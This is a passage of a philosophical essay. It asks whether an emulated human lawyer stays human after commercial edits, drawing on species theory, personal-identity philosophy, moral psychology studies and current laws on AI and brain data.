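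Hull's *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) gave the main argument for the view that species are individuals. Natural selection makes a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, so the generations of an evolving species must form a connected series. Gold needs no such series, because new atoms with 79 protons would be gold even if every earlier gold atom had disappeared. But if an animal exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved today, Hull says it would belong to a new species, because it would have different ancestors. According to Brigandt's *Biological species*, Hull's view remains dominant, at least among biologists.

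Applied strictly, this view excludes emulations even before they are edited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the key condition for being human as having human parents who reproduced sexually. Hull would also include a being that scientists made from scratch if it then had children with ordinary humans. The emulated lawyer meets neither condition, so her membership of the species ended with the scan and no later edit can make any difference.

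The emulation might not need parents of its own if it is the same woman at a later stage of her life. Hull points out that a caterpillar and a butterfly are one organism, although biologists have sometimes put such stages in separate species until they discovered the connection. But unlike a butterfly, which develops from the caterpillar's body, the emulation is not made from any part of the lawyer's body.

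The strict test also gives an odd answer for some clones. A child cloned from one woman's cell would not come from sexual reproduction, and if she were infertile, she would also fail Hull's second condition. Yet hardly anyone would deny that she was human. This suggests that sexual reproduction is only the usual way of inheriting humanity, and that some kinds of copying might also pass it on.

Because people are social animals, Hull also accepts that a computer that functioned as a human being might count as one "from certain perspectives", though not as a member of the species. The emulated lawyer could meet that standard by being a colleague, friend and sister. A task copy that lives for an hour would have far less chance to do so.

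### Counting copying as descent

Hull describes lineages as the result of imperfect copying, in which descendants can change indefinitely and still belong to the same lineage. An owner's snapshots fit this description reasonably well, because a scanner copies a brain, the owner copies the scan, and edits are comparable to mutations.

Rothblatt (2008), in *Are we Transbemans yet?*, argues that copying people's characters in a computer should count as reproduction. She calls a small unit of someone's character a "beme", such as an image of their mother, a tendency to be honest or a way of smiling. In her view, people who copied or blended their bemes in a computer would be breeding without DNA. Since biologists traditionally define a species as organisms that can interbreed, she thinks the definition should widen to include the beings they produce.

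If copying counts as descent, every edited copy of the lawyer is human by descent, however much the edits change it. Hanson's description of emulations as our descendants depends on a similar rule. But it is hard to keep the rule from counting too many things as human. Rothblatt would build minds partly from what people store online, which is closer to training a language model on a diary than to scanning a brain. She would also have psychologists check that a new mind was conscious before admitting it to the species. Consciousness is a trait, so even she does not rely on descent alone.

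A second difficulty comes from human cells. In 1951 doctors took cells from the tumour of an American patient, Henrietta Lacks, and their descendants still divide in laboratories. An unbroken series of copies links them to a human being, but nobody thinks a dish of them is a person. In 1991 the biologist Leigh Van Valen even proposed classifying them as a new species of microbe. A language module copied from the lawyer's brain is human in the way her kidney was, as part of a human. To avoid counting the module as a person, a defender of descent by copying would have to require a whole mind, and then say how much of it can be missing, which can't be settled by looking at ancestry.

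### Clusters of traits and inner causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd defines a species by a cluster of traits that tend to occur together and by the causes that keep them together. Dogs tend to have four legs because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar surroundings. No single trait is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog, but if all we know about Lizzy is that she is a dog, we can infer that she probably has four.

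An unedited emulation has nearly all the mental traits in the human cluster and none of the bodily ones. It has those mental traits for the same immediate reason the original person did, because the model reproduces how the brain works. That would be less true after many rounds of editing. The lawyer's copies would resemble one another because an owner keeps one template and deletes versions that sell fewer contracts. Boyd's account considers causes as well as traits, so this would count somewhat against the copies being human, even if they still slept and told jokes.

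Boyd's account suits a series of edits because a mind can fit the cluster more or less well, but someone has to decide how close a fit counts as human. Suppose a committee lists 100 typical human traits and sets the pass mark at 80. If an owner removes the lawyer's ability to form attachments, she might lose one trait on the list, or a dozen if the committee counted love, grief, jealousy and homesickness separately. Her score would therefore depend on how the committee divided up the traits. Biologists have no pass mark to offer, partly because they seldom need one, since they can tell what species a puppy belongs to from its parents.

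That is also the main objection to Boyd's account as biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he makes similarity the final test, whereas biologists who classify species start from ancestry. He also focuses more on what members of a species share than on how they differ, though some species contain very different forms. A leafcutter ant colony, for example, has a large queen, soldiers with powerful jaws and tiny workers that tend its fungus gardens. A firm might describe its sleepless, devoted lawyers as a human caste, but the comparison is weak. The ants all hatch from the queen's eggs and each form has a place in the colony's life cycle, while the lawyers would differ from other people because an employer wanted them to.

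Michael Devitt argues that a species' essence is the cluster of inner properties, perhaps together with some relations, that causes its typical traits. He says that descent from zebras doesn't explain why a zebra has stripes, and that the explanation must include something inside the animal. Critics answer that some zebras lack the mechanism for stripes and that cats have it too. In later work, Devitt (2023) argues that an individual organism's essence is partly intrinsic and partly historical.

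A human essence of this kind would presumably include whatever makes an embryo grow into a human body. A brain emulation never grows from an embryo and may not model genes, so it would probably lose the essence when the brain is scanned. Someone could adapt Devitt's idea by looking only for the inner causes of human thought. This version would be more lenient towards an edit that suppresses a trait than one that removes its cause, even if both had the same visible result. If an editor weakens the signals that produce grief, the lawyer still has the machinery for grieving, much as a sedated tiger still has whatever makes it fierce, but deleting that machinery would remove one of the causes of human thought.

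### Human nature without a test of membership

Other philosophers keep the phrase "human nature" but define it less strictly. In *Plea for human nature* (2008), Edouard Machery argues that one important notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. In this sense, human nature is the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Machery assumes we already know who is human, so someone who lacks a typical trait is still human, though unusual. He also accepts that human nature can change, and he thinks dark skin, for example, may have stopped being part of it about 7,000 years ago.

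Machery's version would give strange results if emulations could be copied freely. He counts a trait as typical if more than half of humans have it. If emulations count as humans and an owner runs ten billion sleepless copies of the lawyer, humans who need sleep would be in the minority. Needing sleep would then stop being part of human nature, even though biological humans slept as much as before. Sleeplessness wouldn't become part of human nature either, because it would come from an engineer and not from the evolution of the species.

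Grant Ramsey objects to sorting traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. Only a minority of humans go through menopause, for example, but it is one of the species' more distinctive traits. He defines human nature as the pattern of traits across all the lives that people now living could lead. The pattern includes what would happen in circumstances that nobody is in, so it is human nature to die after drinking cyanide even if nobody drinks any this year.

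If an emulation continues the life of the person who was scanned, then being scanned and edited is one of the things that could happen to a living person. On Ramsey's account, the result of any edit, such as loving contracts, would then already be part of human nature, as dying from cyanide is. If the scan ends the person's life, the emulation's behaviour is not part of human nature. The account therefore can't distinguish one edit from another until someone has settled whether the person survives the scan.

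### The five edits compared

The table applies the other accounts to the five test edits and to a lawyer who has replaced her own abilities with rented modules. It assumes that each edit changes nothing else. The columns on traits and inner causes ignore her lack of a body, because counting it would make her fail or nearly fail before any edit.

| Change | Descent by birth (Hull) | Descent by copying (Rothblatt, without the consciousness check) | Cluster of mental traits (Boyd) | Inner causes of human thought (adapted from Devitt) | Typical traits (Machery) |
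|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need for sleep | Not human since the scan | Human | Human, with one trait missing | Probably human, unless sleep shapes how people think | Lacks a typical trait |
| No boredom | Not human since the scan | Human | Human | Human if the editor weakens it, less clear if the editor deletes it | Lacks a typical trait |
| No grief | Not human since the scan | Human | Human if she still loves people | Human if the editor weakens it, less clear if the editor deletes it | Lacks a typical trait |
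| Wanting the job | Not human since the scan | Human | Human, since many people love their work | Human, with the same machinery and a new aim | Loses nothing typical |
| Total loyalty | Not human since the scan | Human | Doubtful if she no longer has plans or fears of her own | Doubtful if the editor deletes her concern for herself | Lacks several typical traits |
| Outsourced modules | Not human since the scan | Unclear, since the parts come from many people | Not human once only modules and an account remain | Not human, since no single mind does the thinking | Lacks nearly all of them |

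Even the last entry in Machery's column describes only how unusual the result would be, because the column doesn't determine who is human. The five edits make no difference under either kind of descent, so anyone who thinks one edit matters more than another must be judging by traits or by the traits' inner causes. The columns for those two differ mainly on edits that hide a capacity without destroying it.

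### Changing into a new species without dying out

Even someone who accepts copying as a form of descent has to say where the human part of a lineage ends. An unbroken line of parents connects every living person to fish, which we don't call human, so biologists need a rule for when one species becomes another.

A population of snails in one lake might change slowly for a million years without splitting, until the last snails look nothing like the first. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson would divide such a lineage into successive species, so the first species would end even though the lineage survived, which palaeontologists call pseudoextinction. The entomologist Willi Hennig recognised a new species only when a lineage splits, so for him the snails remain one species. Hull prefers Hennig's rule if the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould are right that a species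 changes little once it has formed. A species would then be like an organism, which can change only so much before it ceases to exist, and large changes would need a series of species, each splitting from the last.

If an owner keeps improving one template and retires each old version, the copies form a lineage much like the snails'. The number of running copies might rise throughout, and no group of human copies would die without successors. On Simpson's view, we could still conclude that something else had eventually replaced the human copies, but on Hennig's, the copies would remain the same kind after any number of edits, as long as the lineage never split.

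Emulations would split from people with bodies. Hennig held that after any split the old species no longer exists, even if one branch stays exactly as it was. If emulations became a new species, people with bodies would therefore also belong to a new species, even if they had not changed. Hull instead considers how much the split reduces or disrupts the original population. When a small group breaks away at the edge, the parent species continues. Hanson's 1,000 founders would be a very small group in a world of eight billion, so ordinary people would remain the same species and emulations would be the offshoot.

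Some biologists would not call the offshoot a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that biologists have over twenty definitions of the word. One of the best known requires interbreeding, which excludes organisms that reproduce alone, including many plants and bacteria. Emulations reproduce by copying, so they would belong to no species under that definition. A definition based on the resources a population uses might immediately place them in a new species, since they live on electricity and rented hardware.

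Snapshots would let a firm retire every unedited copy of the lawyer and start one again a century later, which isn't possible with the snails. Darwin thought that a species never reappears once it has gone, and Hull regards this as part of what a species is. But the lawyer's file would have existed all along, much as a seed can lie in storage for decades and then grow, so restarting it would differ from a pterodactyl evolving twice. Brigandt notes that efforts to bring back extinct species have led philosophers to look more closely at how species persist through time.

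An owner with a snapshot of the original lawyer could also run her alongside her thousandth edited version, and see whether they understood each other's jokes or could become friends. Biologists can't make the equivalent comparison, so they have to guess whether the first snails in a lineage could have bred with the last.

### Many small edits and a blurred border

Suppose an owner makes 1,000 edits, each too small for anyone to notice. It seems that no single edit that small could turn a human into something else. But if that holds for every edit, the final version is still human by traits, even if it has no friends, no wishes and no interest in anything except clauses. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap.

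If descent through small steps always preserved kind, humans and chimpanzees would be one species. Their last common ancestors lived more than six million years ago. At 25 years a generation, about 240,000 mothers link one of those ancestors to a woman alive today, and each would have seen her daughter as her own kind. A similar line leads from the same ancestors to a living chimpanzee. Humans and chimpanzees are plainly different, so a change of kind can result from many steps that each seem to change nothing.

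Philosophers disagree about which part of the reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact border but nobody can know where it is, so one of the 1,000 edits makes her stop being human. Others think that for some versions in the middle, "she is human" is neither true nor false. A third group treats being human as a matter of degree. If the original lawyer is human to degree 1 and each edit takes away 0.001, then "if this version is human, so is the next" is 99.9 per cent true at every step. Each step therefore seems true, but over 1,000 steps the small losses can add up and take her from 1 to 0.

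On any of these answers, the first version still differs from the last. Hull argued against essences because he thought a definition by essence needed a sharp border between species, and there isn't one. He did not conclude that all species are alike. Similarly, midday is brighter than midnight even though nobody can name the second when evening becomes night.

Some edits may also matter more than others. An edit that changes few connections can have a large effect, just as a single mutation can leave an animal blind. If the 612th edit stopped the lawyer from forming attachments, it would be a much better candidate than any of the previous 611 for the point at which she stopped being human, even if she checked contracts exactly as before.

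Comparing each version only with the one before it would hide the overall change. Suppose an inspector approves 1,000 successive versions because each is 99.9 per cent similar to the last by some measure. If the losses compound, the final version is only about 37 per cent similar to the original (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An inspector who compared every version with the original snapshot would notice the change much sooner, but would still have to choose a cutoff. Lawmakers make this kind of choice when they set the voting age at 18, even though people mature gradually.

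## Who has standing to judge whether an edited mind is still human

If someone has to choose a cutoff, the result may depend on who chooses. The contract lawyer's employer, her sister and her edited copies could examine her thousandth version and disagree about what it is. They might also be answering different questions: whether she belongs to the human species, what rights she has, and whether anyone was entitled to edit her. A court could find, without contradicting itself, that she isn't human, that she can own property, and that editing her was a crime.

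### The lawyer before and after the edit

The lawyer might try to settle the matter in advance. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to a young man who no longer exists.

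The lawyer could similarly leave a snapshot with her sister before an edit and ask her to restore it if the edited version stops caring about their family, whatever that version says. The edited lawyer might later ask her sister to destroy the snapshot.

Parfit thinks a person's survival, like a nation's, consists of connections that can be stronger or weaker. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but someone who knows what happened to its people and political system has nothing more to find out. If he is right, a judge who knows which memories, aims and traits the edit preserved can't discover anything further about whether the lawyer survived, and can only decide how to describe what happened.

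Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the young Russian in Parfit's example is trying to give away what a later self will inherit. If promises bind only the self who makes them, he has no right to give it away. His wife has also had about twenty years to change, so her promise may have lapsed. Beck suggests that if the husband's change counts as a death, she is now his widow, while the document requires the consent of his wife.

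Beck's objection limits what the unedited lawyer can demand. She can leave instructions about her own snapshot, but she can't sign away the existence of the edited mind that comes after her. She doesn't have to, because her sister could start the snapshot and leave the edited lawyer running, whereas only one party can have the Russian's land. The two lawyers would still have to divide their savings.

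The earlier lawyer may also know too little to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not learn any other way and changes what they care about. Her example is an invitation to become a vampire. Paul (2019) writes that if you refuse, "you'll embrace your humanity", but you will be refusing without knowing what a vampire's life is like.

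The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a reply by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, looking seems reasonable, even though nobody can describe what they saw. But this reasoning works only if the box doesn't change what people enjoy, and an edit to the lawyer might change what the lawyer enjoys.

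Parfit quotes a passage from Proust whose narrator dreads losing his friends, and dreads even more that he will one day not mind losing them. A person who is offered an edit to remove her grief might feel the same. Her later self would be content and unable to see what had been so frightening.

Relatives and doctors face a similar conflict when a patient with dementia wants something that her earlier written instructions rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law considers her unable to change those instructions, so others must choose between her past and present wishes. The edited lawyer may reason as well as she ever did, in which case others couldn't ignore her wishes on the grounds that she is incompetent. Her testimony is the most important evidence of whether she is suffering, because only she knows what her life now feels like, but it is much less reliable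 about what she has lost.

### An unedited copy

A copy started from the old snapshot could notice those losses because she has the original's values and can meet the edited lawyer. The young Russian, by contrast, can never meet the landowner he becomes.

Hanson describes a sealed "safe" where two short-lived copies can discuss secrets, and only a single yes or no comes out. An unedited copy of a lawyer could use it to investigate an edit. She would go in with the firm's confidential test results and, if the edited lawyer agreed, the edited lawyer's private memories. She would answer whether the edit had gone further than the original had accepted, then end without revealing anything else.

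But the lawyer's unedited snapshot isn't impartial. She may want the edited lawyer's savings, and she will probably imagine the edit happening to herself. If the snapshot is fifty subjective years old, she may also be shocked by changes that came from experience rather than the edit. Above all, she is likely to judge whether the edited lawyer is still like her. If she were appalled by someone who loves contracts, that wouldn't show the edited lawyer had stopped being human, because plenty of humans would appal her too.

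A firm could instead edit a copy for a year and then reverse the edit without resetting her memory. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and she would have experienced both states. An investigator should question her both before and after the reversal. If she prefers whichever state she is in, her answers are weak evidence about which is better. The method also works better for an edit that weakens her capacity for boredom than for one that removes her capacity for love. Once that capacity was restored, she would remember a year in which she missed nobody, but she would look back on it with her old feelings.

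### Humans judging from a human point of view

Biological humans might claim the right to decide who counts as one of them. Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006) defends part of this claim. Williams argues that the universe doesn't rank creatures by importance, so human beings can matter only from some particular point of view, and they matter from the human one. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking anything else about them. The philosopher Peter Singer would instead judge each individual by traits such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those traits should count when being human doesn't, since people care about both.

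Williams illustrates the point with benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to a real ethical idea, loyalty to one's species, and he ends by asking which side the reader is on.

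An employer who wants to edit out inconvenient human traits is offering something similar. But people who are loyal to humans can still disagree about who is human. The lawyer's sister may see the edited lawyer as one of us, while a neighbour sees her as one of the aliens, and Williams gives neither a way to persuade the other. He also says that people need only ask how they should treat animals, because animals can't argue back, but that it would be a serious mistake to take the same attitude to intelligent aliens. The edited lawyer can argue back, and she can describe growing up in the same town as the people judging her.

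Julian Savulescu, who thinks people would have duties to radically enhanced beings, objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way Williams treats humanity. Grau (2016) replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams is describing how people actually think. Racists usually defend themselves with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to need no further support. The difference is real, but Williams himself admits that it doesn't prove the preference for humans is innocent. Grau also accepts that a non-human could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. On his view, a jury could decide that the lawyer is no longer human without deciding that she has no rights.

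Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, compare loyalty to humanity with loyalty to family. A man may save his drowning brother before two strangers, but he may not choose one person over two because that one shares his race, since the preference has to rest on a valuable attachment. They conclude that partiality for humanity could at most set limits on enhancement. The edited lawyer's sister may even have more reason to favour her than most biological humans, since the sisters share decades of history and she shares none with most other people.

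Hanson asks humans to look at the em world as its residents do, because he wants them to consult more than their loyalties. He says parents may disown children whose values they reject, but should first try hard to see things as the children do. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson accepts that readers who still reject the em world may be staying true to their core values.

Alexander distrusts people who approve of their descendants' values in advance, because he thinks they are usually imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. As evidence, he recalls how angry readers were at a science fiction author for imagining a pleasant future in which rape was legal. He admits it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who happily work eighteen hours a day. He calls his own values "provincial and arbitrary" but says he would defend them anyway.

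A judge could listen carefully to emulations, as Hanson asks, and still reject their way of life, as Alexander might. Alexander's position is a good reason not to create such workers, but it gives him much less authority over one who already exists, because she has provincial values of her own.

### How people judge a changed person

In experiments published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols tested how people decide whether someone is still the same person. They asked participants to imagine a man who had received a partial brain transplant after an accident. In different versions he lost his memories, his desires, his ability to recognise objects or his moral conscience. Participants thought he had changed most when he lost his conscience. The researchers also asked about imaginary pills that each altered one trait, and again moral traits mattered most.

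A 2015 survey covered 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS mainly affects movement and Alzheimer's usually begins with memory loss, while frontotemporal dementia can make a kind person callous. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else. Changes in moral traits predicted this feeling best, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The survey can't fully separate the effect of moral change from the strain of living with it, but it involved real families rather than thought experiments about transplants.

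Judges like these would probably care little whether the lawyer slept. They would care much more about an edit that made her indifferent to her friends, or loyal enough to her lineage to betray everyone else. But the survey measured whether relatives saw the same person, which is a different judgement from whether that person is still human. A woman who says her husband has become a stranger doesn't usually mean that he is no longer human.

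Approval also affects these judgements. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three studies in 2014 in which people tended to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered good. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about the behaviour, each side tended to see the true self in whatever it approved of. Kevin Tobia found a similar bias in 2015. He told some people about a kind man who became cruel after a brain injury and others about a cruel man who became kind. The two changes were equally large, but people were more likely to say that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person.

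This is a problem for any supposedly impartial panel. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public admire devotion to work, that everyone else dislikes it, and that panellists judge the edit accordingly. If an official draws panels of 12 at random, about 67 per cent will have a majority for the edit, 16 per cent will have a majority against it, and the rest will tie. The lawyer's status would depend partly on the draw. A larger panel would give more consistent results, but it would only measure more accurately what the public likes.

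An organiser could expose the bias by telling half the panel that the edited lawyer came first, a check on the judges that resembles the reversal test. If panellists say that going from restless to patient destroys her identity but going from patient to restless doesn't, they are judging whether they like the change.

### Courts and legislatures

Legislators have barely considered emulations, but several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also rules it out for animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred state bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, weather, bodies of water and many other things.

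These laws may apply to the lawyer because she is software that does intelligent work, and many legal definitions of AI cover any machine-based system that works out from its inputs what to produce. A court could argue that they don't apply, since their drafters had designed or trained systems in mind and nobody designed her. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 defines AI broadly enough to include software that simulates human thinking and would declare such systems non-sentient, so a court could rule against an emulation without anyone having examined it.

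None of these laws depends on how much an owner has edited an emulation, so an untouched copy of the lawyer would do no better than her thousandth version. Federal law doesn't help her much either. A 2002 statute says that "person" and "human being" include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, and an emulation is never born. The word "include" doesn't rule out others, though, and corporations are already legal persons without being human.

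Laws on brain data start from the opposite concern, protecting people from technology. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete data that the company's headset had recorded from a former senator, Guido Girardi. A brain scan is presumably brain data too. If the biological lawyer survived a scan and later demanded that a firm delete it, a court order granting the demand might also end the emulation, who would have strong reason to oppose it.

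In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They asked governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warned against employers using the technology to monitor their staff's productivity. Those concerns fit the lawyer's situation closely, but the recommendation covers devices that measure or alter a nervous system, and her opponents would say she doesn't have one.

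Expert forecasts suggest that the law may change slowly. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computers capable of experience. Respondents judged brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle. They expected that within a decade of the first digital minds, public support would be moderate for basic protection from harm but limited for full civil rights. They also thought the public would greatly underestimate how much such minds could suffer or flourish. For these questions, Caviola and Saad told them to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system, so an emulation that remembers a childhood and has living relatives might win sympathy sooner. The sample probably overrepresented people who already took digital minds seriously.

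*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on institutions for the rights of digital beings, because some solutions are possible only if work starts before AI speeds everything up. Early rules could also be fairer, because a legislator who doesn't know whether she will own emulations or become one has less reason to favour either side. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving some AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An emulation could use all of these rights without first proving that it was human.

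Courts are better than legislatures at examining one mind's history. Hanson notes that archived copies could show what an emulation knew and intended, so a judge could run the lawyer's snapshot from the morning she signed and ask her what she knew and intended. But courts tend to avoid novel claims to personhood. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two against ordering the release of Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, and treated whether to recognize such claims as a matter for the legislature.

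Courts are also slow. A two-year lawsuit would last 2,000 subjective years for a lawyer running at a thousand times human speed. The court could pause her, or appoint emulated judges who run as fast as she does, but those judges would be ruling on the status of minds like their own.

### The firm that profits

The firm knows more about the edit than anyone else, since it may have tested the edit on thousands of copies. It also has the most to gain from a particular answer. The firm will want the lawyer to count as a person who can consent when it needs her signature, but it may prefer to classify her as equipment once the edit is complete.

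A law that gave rights only to humans would give firms another reason to remove an emulation's human traits, even those that had no effect on its work. Suppose a committee lists 100 human traits and sets the pass mark at 80, and the law entitles every emulation that passes to four hours of leisure a day, which costs the firm $8 in hardware. The firm could save $8 million a day by editing a million copies until each scored 79.

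Its records should therefore be available to whoever does judge, and its opinion should carry no weight.

### Matching the judge to the question

Biologists are best placed to say whether the lawyer belongs to *Homo sapiens*, because the answer depends on what they mean by a species. They have no special authority over the everyday word "human". People will settle what that word means by how they live and talk with emulations, and emulations will help settle it by how they use the word themselves. Either answer matters less if no owner can gain by changing it.

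Deciding rights requires a legislature to set a general rule and a court to apply it. The edited lawyer should be the main witness, because whether she suffers and what she wants are facts about her as she is now. Experts should also test her, because her owner may have removed her complaints without removing their cause.

If a firm wants to edit an emulated lawyer, she has the best claim to decide, before the edit, whether it may. If a dispute arises afterwards, an unedited copy can say what she would have accepted, and an independent court can decide whether the firm respected those limits. The edited lawyer's approval can't make the edit permissible after the fact, but she should have a say in whether anyone reverses it.

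A firm could try to defeat this arrangement by deleting every earlier snapshot. When a company shreds documents it had a duty to keep, courts can assume that the documents would have harmed its case. A judge could assume the same about a deleted snapshot that would have served as a lawyer.
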